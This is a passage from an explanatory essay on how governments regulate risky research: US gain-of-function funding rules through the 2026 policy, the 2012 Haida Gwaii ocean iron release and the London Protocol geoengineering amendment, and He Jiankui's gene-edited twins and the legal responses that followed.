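A licensing rule applies regardless of who paid for an experiment, so it could cover work that a funding rule would miss. It also lets a government intervene before publication. But it applies after the researchers have finished, when people in other countries may already have the manuscript. The Dutch government granted the licence, so nobody found out whether it could have enforced a refusal.

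### American rules from 2012 to 2025

While the NSABB was meeting in March 2012, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results people could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The policy required federal agencies to identify and monitor such projects among those they funded. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre in Baltimore, welcomed a system that would raise the question of misuse at the start of a project, which he thought fairer to the scientists and the journals. Keim criticised the policy for not requiring review by anyone without a stake in the research. He doubted that scientists could coolly weigh the risks of work they expected to benefit from.

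Researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February the government released two more policy documents on work with certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

The government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for some experiments that could make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or contagious. People usually call such work gain-of-function research, although the term can also cover harmless experiments that give an organism a new ability. A separate policy from the same year, on how universities and other institutions should oversee dual-use research, stayed in place when the funding pause ended.

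That happened in December 2017. According to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), NIH would again consider proposals to make viruses more dangerous, but only with an extra layer of review before the final decision. A government framework from the same year described how agencies should examine research on potential pandemic pathogens. Whether the research should be done would now be considered before it was funded, as Inglesby had wanted.

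The Covid-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan revived the issue. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined the separate rules and widened the range of studies needing special review. It was still narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the new policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

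The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

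NIH issued instructions on ending or suspending projects, but no replacement policy had appeared by September. Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the agency, said he was very disappointed. The replacement came more than fourteen months after the order.

### What is in force in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and made public on 28 July, sets the current rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules.

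To meet the definition, research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance to public health or the economy. The seven outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of such research, concludes that the ban would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, since transmissibility and host range were the two features that had worried Keim.

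A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could produce one of the outcomes without carrying a substantial risk of it. Agencies may fund this work only after an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. The scope of the ban therefore depends largely on the difference between a substantial risk and a mere possibility. The government defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

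The review body partly answers Keim's old complaint, because its members must have no conflicts of interest. But scientists still classify their own proposals first, and their institutions certify the result. Agencies check these declarations, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those that place the work outside the definition. Scientists must halt work that unexpectedly meets the definition and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

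Parts of this system don't exist yet. One passage of the July document gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still included NIH's guidance among the things to watch for. Until the guidance and the review system are ready, the May 2025 suspension continues, and projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remain on hold. A scientist therefore can't get federal money for such work in late 2026, even for a project that may eventually pass review.

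That delay may do harm too. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy could turn out to be both if reviewers block useful work while researchers fail to flag dangerous work.

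### Work that the funding rules miss

American controls on these experiments mostly work through grants. This suits research like the 2011 experiments, since NIH funded both and could attach conditions to its money in Rotterdam as well as in Wisconsin. The controls have much less effect on scientists who don't need that money.

Officials have known about this gap for years. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer on the NSABB, said the board would ideally want a policy that applied broadly, but that enforcing one was beyond its charge. In a footnote to the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government accepts that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take further legislation. An interagency group is to explore how to deal with privately funded work.

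The rules partly cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science money must also check its privately funded research and report any that meets the definitions. The funding ban does not require it to stop that research, although the government strongly encourages it to plan how it would. The government only asks a company with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing may count against it if it ever applies for funding. Separate laws on exports and on possessing listed pathogens apply regardless of who funds the work, but they were not designed to decide whether an experiment is worth its risks.

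The 2026 policy has a similar gap for foreign research. It bars federal money for life-science research in countries that the government lists as a concern and requires checks on riskier projects elsewhere, but it cannot bind a foreign laboratory that has its own funding. If the Dutch government had paid for Fouchier's experiments, an American funding ban would not have applied to them.

The rules have changed least on publication, where the crisis of 2011 began. Federally funded scientists may have to take agreed precautions before they share results, but the US government only suggests that journals consider stricter review for potentially dangerous papers. An editor who received a manuscript like Fouchier's from a privately funded laboratory could still publish it without asking the government.

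The horsepox synthesis, a few years after the bird flu papers, shows how much these gaps could allow. A university laboratory in Canada did the work with money from an American company. Horsepox appears to be extinct in nature, so recreating it would probably fall within the new definition of dangerous research if it could cause serious harm. But a ban on federal funding would not have stopped this privately funded work.

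## The iron dumping off Haida Gwaii in 2012

Conditions on research grants could not have prevented the iron release off Haida Gwaii, because the village of Old Massett financed the company responsible, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. In the summer of 2012 the company's crew left Masset, near the northern end of the islands, on a fishing boat called the Ocean Pearl. They scattered about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate and 20 tonnes of iron oxide into the Pacific some 200 nautical miles (370 km) to the west, in international waters. The company's chief scientist was Russ George, an American businessman.

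The crew released 90 tons of iron sulphate in July, 10 tons of iron oxide in August, and 10 more tons of each some days later, according to *More animal plankton after iron fertilisation?*, a summary from the CPR Survey, a project that samples plankton from commercial ships. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* called it the largest deliberate fertilisation of the ocean up to that time. Iron sulphate is a common lawn treatment, so many people with a boat and enough money could have done the same.

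### Plankton, salmon and carbon credits

Phytoplankton are microscopic plants that drift near the surface of the sea and need tiny amounts of iron. In some parts of the ocean, including the subarctic North Pacific, the water has plenty of other nutrients but so little iron that phytoplankton stay scarce. Adding iron there can set off a bloom, a burst of growth visible in satellite images.

The company expected to benefit in two ways. The first was more salmon, since young salmon eat small animals that live on phytoplankton. John Disney, the company's president, argued that climate change had reduced the iron in the ocean, starving the plankton, so young salmon could no longer grow fast enough to escape their predators (*Haida company facing controversy over Pacific Ocean iron dust dump*, a news story reposted by the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor).

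The other expected benefit was income from carbon credits, certificates that buyers can set against their own emissions. Phytoplankton absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. If some of that carbon sinks into the deep ocean, it could stay there for hundreds or thousands of years. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*, a review of treaty negotiations on using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide, says scientists assume that some of the carbon sinks, but nobody has proved it.

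The aims of feeding salmon and selling carbon credits compete to some extent. When animals near the surface eat phytoplankton, they breathe much of the carbon back out, so that carbon doesn't reach the deep ocean. To sell credits honestly, the company would have had to measure how much carbon sank and stayed down, which can't be determined from a picture of a bloom.

### Who agreed to it

Old Massett's members voted to put $2.5 million into the company and expected to recover it from the sale of credits. The village hired George and authorised the release, so he acted less alone than Morris, who consulted nobody before releasing his worm.

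*Geoengineering at the “Edge of the World”*, by the geographers Kate Gannon and Mike Hulme, examines how islanders saw the project. Gannon visited in 2013 and 2014 for the study and interviewed more than 40 people with a strong interest in the project. According to the Haida Gwaii Observer's *Divided worldviews at play in debate over ocean fertilization*, she found that many supporters in Old Massett saw themselves as looking after a damaged environment. Jobs were scarce, and the project offered the village an income that did not depend on fishing, logging or the Canadian government. She thought this mattered a great deal to a community that had fought for its autonomy.

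She had planned to hold group discussions but decided the subject was too sensitive. Instead, she asked 26 people to rank statements about ocean fertilisation by how much they agreed with each. Their answers fell into three main groups. The first thought fertilisation interfered with a natural order, the second wanted to test it, and the third thought people understood the ocean too poorly to try it yet. More data might have persuaded the second and third groups, but probably not the first.

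Other Haida bodies did not share Old Massett's view. Hereditary and elected Haida leaders said such projects posed "unacceptable risks to the marine environment". The Council of the Haida Nation quickly distanced itself from the release, according to The Northern View's *More consultation needed on ocean fertilization experiment*. The village could decide by vote how to spend its own money, but it could not consent on behalf of other Haida communities or anyone else who depended on the North Pacific.

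Old Massett's leaders defended the project against outsiders too. In CBC News' *B.C. village's ocean fertilization experiment probed*, Ken Rea complained that critics called the project dumping and called it rogue without any evidence, and said the village had the evidence. The company collected some data, but much less than it needed to support its claims.

### What anyone could measure

A phytoplankton bloom did appear. Satellites estimate phytoplankton from chlorophyll, the green pigment in plants. Deep Sea News' *Satellite imagery of the rogue Canadian iron dumping experiment* (2012) reported that chlorophyll in the release area was 2 to 5 milligrams per cubic metre above its level in a ten-year satellite record. The bloom had mostly gone by 5–12 September, though Batten and Gower (2014), in *Did the iron fertilization near Haida Gwaii in 2012 affect the pelagic...*, could still detect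 it later that month. Disney claimed the bloom covered 10,000 square kilometres.

The iron very probably caused at least part of this growth, since the bloom was unusual for the area and followed the release. But the company had put the iron into a Haida eddy, one of the slowly turning bodies of water that form off the islands' southern tip. These eddies can be 150 to 300 km across and last for more than a year. They carry coastal water and plankton out to sea, so plankton inside one may grow differently from plankton outside it even without added iron. Scientists said the eddy was one of the worst places in the Pacific for such an experiment because nobody could isolate the effect of the iron (McKnight, 2012, *Iron-fertilizing experiment took place in worst possible spot, say scientists*).

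The next link in the food chain is zooplankton, the small drifting animals that eat phytoplankton. Batten and Gower compared samples that commercial ships had collected near the site between April and October 2012 with samples from the same region in 2000–2011. This was probably the best evidence available, and CPR Survey raised the possibility that zooplankton had increased. But ships on their regular routes do not sample the treated water and a matching untreated patch side by side, so an unusual count in 2012 could reflect the iron, the eddy or an unusual year.

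In autumn 2013, pink salmon returned to Alaska and northern British Columbia in record numbers, and George credited the iron. The timing made this possible, because pink salmon usually spend about a year and a half at sea, so these fish were in the ocean during the bloom. But nobody had tracked which of them fed in the treated eddy, and salmon numbers vary for many other reasons. George's successor at the company said there was no evidence of a direct link.

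The company had no reliable measurement of how much carbon sank, so it had no sound basis for selling credits. Its directors removed George after accusing him of, among other things, failing to share his methods for verifying how much greenhouse gas the bloom had captured, and falsely claiming a physics degree and expertise in iron fertilisation. Some years later the company's website listed a NASA satellite study of the bloom's size and a draft conference paper on data from underwater gliders, but no peer-reviewed paper on the release.

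The company treated a single patch once, so even excellent instruments would not have made the trial convincing. The trial needed to compare several treated patches with similar untreated ones and follow the carbon into deep water. Repeating it in other years would have helped separate the iron's effect from differences between years.

Disney said the company had not found a single negative side effect, but the experiment could not isolate harm any better than it could isolate benefits. The known risks of ocean fertilisation include harmful algal blooms, loss of oxygen and disturbed food webs. Nothing published about this release shows that it caused any of these, but the data were too limited to rule them out.

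### Planktos and the rules of 2008

In early 2007, George's company Planktos announced plans to release iron off the Galapagos Islands that June and sell carbon credits. The project never happened, but the announcement led governments to write the rules that applied in 2012.

They did most of this work under two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. Governments intend the Protocol to replace the Convention eventually, but some countries, including the United States, have joined only the Convention. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, hosts their meetings. IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP* gives a history of the negotiations. After Planktos announced its plan, the treaties' scientific advisers issued a statement of concern about iron fertilisation. Member governments endorsed the statement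 in November 2007 and said that current knowledge did not justify large-scale projects.

In October 2008 the parties agreed in a resolution that governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and should judge each research proposal individually. In 2010 the parties adopted a framework for judging proposals.

Earlier in 2008, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a separate treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, had asked governments to ensure that fertilisation did not take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system of control. The only exception was for small studies in coastal waters, which clearly did not cover the Haida Gwaii release because it was neither small nor coastal. Whether the release counted as research under the London resolution was more open to argument.

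But neither decision was legally binding, and both were addressed to governments. A private company had to obey them only if a government put them into national law and enforced that law. The treaty parties knew this was a weakness. In 2009 they had eight options for stronger rules, which they debated for years. At a working group meeting in Bonn from 3 to 6 July 2012, Australia presented the text of a binding amendment. The Ocean Pearl began releasing iron that month.

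### What Canada knew and did

Canadian officials had some warning. The organisers said that officials had known about the project without stopping it, and that it broke no law (Jones, 2012, *Canadian government 'knew about sea fertilizing'*). But a spokesman for the environment minister said the department had told the company that putting iron in the sea, inside or outside the 200-mile limit, would break Canadian law unless it was for legitimate research (CityNews 1130, 2012, *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean*). The department had never received an application. Old Massett's local government, known as the band, insisted that the release was lawful research.

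Both accounts can be true. Officials could have known of the plan, warned the company, and then waited for an application that never came. They may not have known when the boat would sail. But a warning that relies on the recipient to take the next step works only if the recipient thinks the rule applies to them, and the company did not think it did.

After the story became public, Canada's environment minister called the release "rogue science" and opened an investigation. Canada reported the incident at the treaty meeting that began in London on 29 October. The parties approved a formal statement of concern about iron fertilisation west of Canada and had it sent to the media. They had issued a similar statement about Planktos before any iron went into the water, but this time they were responding to a release that had already happened.

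In March 2013 enforcement officers obtained warrants to search the Ocean Pearl and the offices of the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation and a seafood company. The corporation asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to set the warrants aside or, failing that, to declare the alleged offences unenforceable under Canadian law. Justice Peter Voith refused. According to The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*, the corporation then faced as many as ten charges.

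The Canadian government was still investigating the release in April 2016, according to iPolitics (*Canada still investigating Haida Gwaii ocean fertilizing; new experiment proposed in Chile*, 2016). After Gannon and Hulme published their study in 2018, the Haida Gwaii Observer reported that the investigation had not led to charges. Without a trial, no court had to decide whether the release was legitimate research or whether Canadian law applied that far out to sea. A company with a similar plan would therefore learn little from the case about what it could legally do.

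### How the 2013 amendment would work

The parties to the London Protocol responded faster than the Canadian prosecutors, at least formally. Australia, Nigeria and South Korea proposed an amendment in April 2013, and the parties adopted it on 18 October. It covers marine geoengineering, which the Protocol defines as deliberate intervention in the sea that is meant to manipulate natural processes and could have harmful effects.

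The central rule, in a new article 6bis, is that governments must not allow anyone to place matter in the sea from ships, aircraft or structures for an activity listed in annex 4, unless the annex allows a permit for it. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed.

The amendment's prohibition applies only to the methods listed in annex 4, as Columbia Law School explains. A company that sinks seaweed to store carbon, for example, does not need a permit under article 6bis. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* is therefore misleading when it describes the annex as a "positive list" of methods that may proceed once proven safe.

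Annex 4 allows ocean fertilisation permits for research but not for commercial use. The national government uses an assessment framework in annex 5 to decide whether a proposal qualifies. It must consider whether the scientific purpose is genuine and whether the risks are acceptable, and any permit must require monitoring and reporting. The treaty parties have also said that economic interests should not influence the research and that nobody should gain financially from it.

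The Haida Gwaii project would have struggled to pass. It collected some data, but its backers had planned from the start to recover their money through carbon credits. The project also released the iron where the results would be hard to interpret, a problem that a competent scientific review would probably have noticed beforehand.

The amendment may not have stopped the boat. Canada already claimed that its own law banned such releases except for legitimate research, and the company sailed without applying for permission. A binding treaty would have removed some of the doubt about what the law required. The treaty would matter more if a company chose to sail from a Protocol member with no such law, because that country would have to adopt one.

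### Waiting for ratification

The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it, or 37 governments if there are 55 parties. OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026), a review for the treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic, lists nine that have: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada is not among them, although the ship used for the release that immediately preceded the amendment sailed from a Canadian port.

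At the average rate so far, nine acceptances in nearly thirteen years, the other 28 would take about forty years. The total has risen faster recently, from the six that Columbia Law School counted after the parties' meeting in late 2024 to the nine that IMO listed in 2025. But even at three a year, they would take more than nine years. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, from the 2025 meeting, the parties said they had developed a work plan to increase ratifications.

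The amendment would leave gaps even after it entered into force. Columbia Law School's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) points out that it would bind only parties to the Protocol, so it would not bind the United States, where Planktos was based. A company could operate from a country outside the treaty, though that country's own rules might still restrict it.

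The amendment has had some influence without being in force, because governments can adopt its rules in their own laws. They can then require permits and impose penalties without waiting for 37 governments to agree. The Netherlands adopted the rules in a 2018 act. Germany has gone further and banned all marine geoengineering except ocean fertilisation for research, although it is revising the law to allow research on other methods.

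At their meeting in late 2024, the parties disagreed about whether to add other methods to the list, such as putting alkaline minerals in seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. The United Kingdom argued that changing an amendment that was not yet in force would cause confusion and might discourage countries from ratifying it. The Netherlands saw no such problem. The United States wanted any new resolution to leave room for future uses beyond research. The parties agreed only to keep working on the question.

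At their meeting in London on 5–9 October 2026, they adopted assessment frameworks for research into three methods. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) lists these as ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances, and sinking plant or other biological material. A proposal must have a legitimate scientific purpose and include an assessment of environmental risks, consultation, peer review, monitoring and open reporting. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) stressed that the frameworks do not give commercial projects general permission to go ahead.

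The October decision gives regulators a common way to judge proposals for methods that annex 4 does not yet cover. The 2013 prohibition is still not binding, because more governments need to accept it first. The decision also helps only when someone submits a proposal, which the company did not do in 2012.

### Later attempts

The Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation had planned more fertilisations but never carried them out, and it later became inactive. The investigation and the publicity may have stopped it, but so may the split with George and the lack of evidence that it had anything to sell. But in 2016 one of its former directors said that he wanted to carry out another fertilisation, off South America.

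Private interest in altering the ocean has grown since then, mostly in methods other than adding iron. OSPAR reports that the number of start-ups working on ways to remove carbon dioxide using the sea roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, to more than fifty. Early companies mostly worked on fertilisation or on pumping up nutrient-rich water from the deep. Newer ones tend to grow or sink seaweed, or to add alkaline minerals. Many have sold credits in advance, much as Old Massett had hoped to do, although the science is uncertain.

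The treaty rules may have contributed to the move away from iron, since fertilisation is the only method they single out, but there are other possible explanations. OSPAR attributes the interest in seaweed to how easily companies can grow it at scale and to its possible side benefits, such as habitat for other species. Whatever the reason, a prohibition that names one technique does little to restrain businesses that have moved on to others.

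A national regulator has sometimes had more effect. In Cornwall, in south-west England, the company Planetary Technologies ran a trial that added alkaline material to the sea through a wastewater system. It then proposed a second trial, which local people opposed because they said the company had not been open enough or consulted enough. The company withdrew the proposal until it could give the regulator more information. Unlike the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, it had asked first, so people could object before it added more material to the sea.

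## The gene-edited babies of 2018

Unlike the company in Cornwall, He Jiankui (He is his surname), a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, hid his experiment from almost everyone who could have stopped it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were "as healthy as any other babies", he said in a recording that NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* replayed. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019.

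These were the first known births after heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. Doctors had already edited patients' genes, but only in cells such as blood or liver, so the patients' descendants could not inherit any mistakes.

### What the edit was for

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a molecular tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. The cell then repairs the cut, often imperfectly, and a faulty repair can disable a gene. He targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter immune cells. Some people inherit two broken copies of this gene, and HIV rarely infects them. He wanted to give the twins the same protection.

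The data he showed at a conference in Hong Kong two days later suggested that the editing had partly worked at best. One twin had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other still had an intact copy, so the virus could probably infect her. Neither twin had the exact change that naturally protects some people, and he had not shown that the new versions would protect anyone.

CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place, producing off-target edits. Even when the cut is in the right place, the cell can delete or insert the wrong DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that several studies have found that CRISPR-Cas9 makes large unintended changes in human embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

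Testing an edited embryo before implantation is an unreliable safeguard because the embryo may be mosaic, meaning that its cells don't all have the same DNA. This happens when the editing tool misses some cells or edits them differently. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a fifth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and the clinic tests five cells at random, the chance that all five look fine is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In practice the test is even less reliable, because clinics take the cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta and not the child.

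Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that in 2020 the American science and medicine academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could verify every cell before implantation. He Jiankui had gone ahead two years earlier, with an older and cruder tool than scientists have now.

### Why the medical need was weak

The twins were never likely to be born with HIV. Their father had the virus but their mother did not, and clinics can prevent infection from a father by washing the sperm before fertilisation. The edit could therefore only protect the girls from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in much simpler ways. Losing CCR5 may also be harmful, since people without it seem more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus.

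The best medical case for editing embryos involves couples who would pass a serious genetic disease to every child. Most couples at risk will have some healthy embryos, which a clinic can identify by testing. But if a disease appears in anyone with two faulty copies of a gene, and both parents have two, every embryo will inherit the disease and testing cannot find a healthy one.

Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit, and probably not even that many. The academies thought that India might have up to 200 couples who were certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa could have thousands whose embryos would all carry the mutations for sickle cell disease. He Jiankui's volunteers were in none of these groups. He exposed children to a new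 and poorly understood risk to prevent an infection they would probably never have caught.

### Secrecy and consent

Investigators from Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had raised his own money, deliberately avoided supervision, and used a forged certificate of ethical approval. A court later found that he and his colleagues had also deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos. He could start the pregnancies without anyone's agreement only because he had faked the ethical approval that the rules required.

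The couples agreed, but it is doubtful that they understood what they were agreeing to. The consent form described the work as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine, although it involved editing embryos. Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, and investigators found that the team had sent other people to take the men's blood tests. Joining the experiment may have been the only way for these couples to get treatment in China, which would have given them a strong reason to sign whatever the form said.

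Several American scientists knew of the plan or suspected it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018. He objected, but stayed on as an adviser for months. Stephen Quake of Stanford, who had once supervised He Jiankui's research, urged him to get ethical approval, and Stanford later cleared Quake of misconduct. Neither man raised a public alarm. It wasn't obvious whom they should have told, and the ones who advised caution may have thought they had done enough. (What this silence implies for early warning belongs with the other institutional lessons.)

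The case only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories could edit embryos, and several had done so without starting a pregnancy, so the most willing scientist decided the outcome. But in its pure form the curse involves people who sincerely overestimate the benefits of acting, and they would have no need for secrecy or a forged certificate. The court concluded that He Jiankui and his colleagues had been pursuing fame and profit.

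### Who was exposed

Lulu, Nana and the third child bore nearly all the physical risk. Their future children could bear some of it too, if the edits are present in the cells that become eggs or sperm.

An edited gene spreads only from parent to child. Someone with one altered copy has a one-in-two chance of passing it to each child. If she and all her descendants have two children each, the expected number of carriers stays at one per generation. By contrast, a virus that each patient passes to two others causes more than a thousand new infections in the tenth round. Three edited children therefore could not endanger the world the way an escaped strain of bird flu might.

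According to Undark, experts have concluded that it would be difficult to remove a gene edit from the population or limit its spread. The difficulty is more moral than technical, because the direct way to stop an edit from spreading is to tell the people who carry it not to have children.

Other people were exposed less directly. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that a company in a hurry will make a mistake that sets back the whole field. Families who might have benefited from careful research would then lose a possible treatment, though not their health. Another risk is that editing for appearance or intelligence becomes normal. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would then use it reluctantly, because others had. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination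 and is offered a way to change a child's skin colour.

Nobody has publicly shown that the three children are ill. The objection about harm is therefore mostly that the editing exposed them to a risk not worth taking, whatever happens to them. They might have been born from the same embryos without any editing, so the edits could leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. That comparison isn't always possible in reproductive ethics, because a different choice often means that a different child exists.

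The legitimacy objection is harder to apply here than in the earlier cases. Parents make decisions for children who can't consent, including the decision to have them at all, and many people think the state should stay out of those decisions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy centre, said in 2018 that an embryo before implantation "is not an actual person but a possible person". Hurlbut replies that a technology that affects the species is a matter for society, not just for customers. His argument is stronger against a large industry than against one family. Critics of He Jiankui didn't need it, because the parents had been misled and so hadn't made the decision either.

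### China's courts and codes

He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December that year, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on the law against practising medicine without a licence. A qualified doctor who did the same thing more openly might have been harder to convict.

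China then closed the gap by adding to Article 336 of its criminal code "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies", as quoted in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The change took effect in March 2021, with a maximum of seven years in prison for the worst cases. BioEdge calls this retrospective legislation that justifies jailing He Jiankui, but the court had already convicted him under the older offence. A new civil code, in force since January 2021, also requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law, respect ethical principles and avoid endangering health.

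These changes responded to one act, and a later death in Shanghai suggests that the wider problem of weak oversight remains. According to Antena 3's *Au plătit 860.000 de dolari pe un experiment*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment aimed at her brain. Her parents said they had paid $860,000 towards developing it and that nobody warned them she might die. The hospital's ethics committee found that the treatment had caused the death, but neither the doctors nor the institutions made it public.

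Her descendants could not have inherited that edit, unlike those He Jiankui made. But Joy Zhang, who studies science governance at the University of Kent, found this case more worrying than his, because the scientists were established figures at one of China's best universities. Scientists can disown an outsider more easily than they can restrain leading members of their own profession.

### The argument over a moratorium

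In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two of CRISPR's developers, called in the journal Nature for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm. They suggested that it last for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, but it would first have to announce its plans, consult other countries, and judge whether its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

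Jennifer Doudna, another of CRISPR's inventors, did not sign. She preferred strict conditions and worried that a moratorium would last indefinitely without offering a path to responsible use. David Baltimore, a biologist who had chaired the Hong Kong conference's organising committee, thought that rigid rules would be hard to reverse as the science improved. Other critics pointed out that He Jiankui had ignored the existing rules, so another declaration would not have stopped him.

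The critics were probably right that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, but it can still influence people who want to behave well and are looking for permission. In a 2017 report, the American academies said that trials of heritable editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, including a lack of reasonable alternatives. He Jiankui cited the report to justify his experiment, which clearly did not meet those conditions. When guidance allows trials under certain conditions, the most optimistic scientist can decide that the conditions have been met. A ban until a fixed date, such as 2024, leaves less to interpret.

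The official bodies mostly proposed conditions for using embryo editing. In a 2020 report, the academies said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and that the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases in couples with few or no other options. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended an international registry of research, cooperation to prevent medical travel that evades the rules, and a confidential way to report unsafe or illegal work. The last proposal directly addressed the silence around He Jiankui, but WHO could not make governments adopt any of these measures.

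By 2025 the idea of a fixed pause had returned. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies for cell and gene therapy, one international and one American, called for a ten-year moratorium. The alliance's chief executive told NPR that heritable editing was "a terrible solution in search of a problem". These groups represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients, so they have an interest in keeping their own work separate from embryo editing, though they may still be right. They also estimated, according to Undark, that fully understanding the risks would take much more than a decade, so their moratorium would end before that research was complete.

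### How the American bar works

The United States restricts gene-edited babies through a short clause, known as a rider, that Congress has attached to a spending bill every year for about a decade, rather than through a criminal law.

Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the 2027 fiscal year, the U.S. Congress bars the agency from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone deliberately creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the exemption can't take effect and the trial can't lawfully begin.

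The House of Representatives passed that bill on 4 June 2026. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the clause may be a step towards tighter limits, but it mostly continues what Congress was already doing. In late September, NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) still described such births as illegal in the United States.

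Unlike the bird flu funding rules, the rider restricts privately funded companies, because they need the FDA's permission too. But it doesn't stop private laboratories from editing embryos that they never implant, and it doesn't apply to clinics abroad. It also expires unless Congress renews it. Since the FDA may not consider an application at all, it can't use one to work out what evidence of safety it would want. Hurlbut thinks the rider has "held a line" and allowed time for a public discussion, but that scientists have become somewhat less interested in having one.

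Other countries have chosen permanent laws. Hunt counts 70 countries with a ban. Japan considered legislating in 2019 but decided against it because nobody there was using the technique on patients, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). It reconsidered as the research progressed. *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that the law, passed in July 2026, allows up to ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo.

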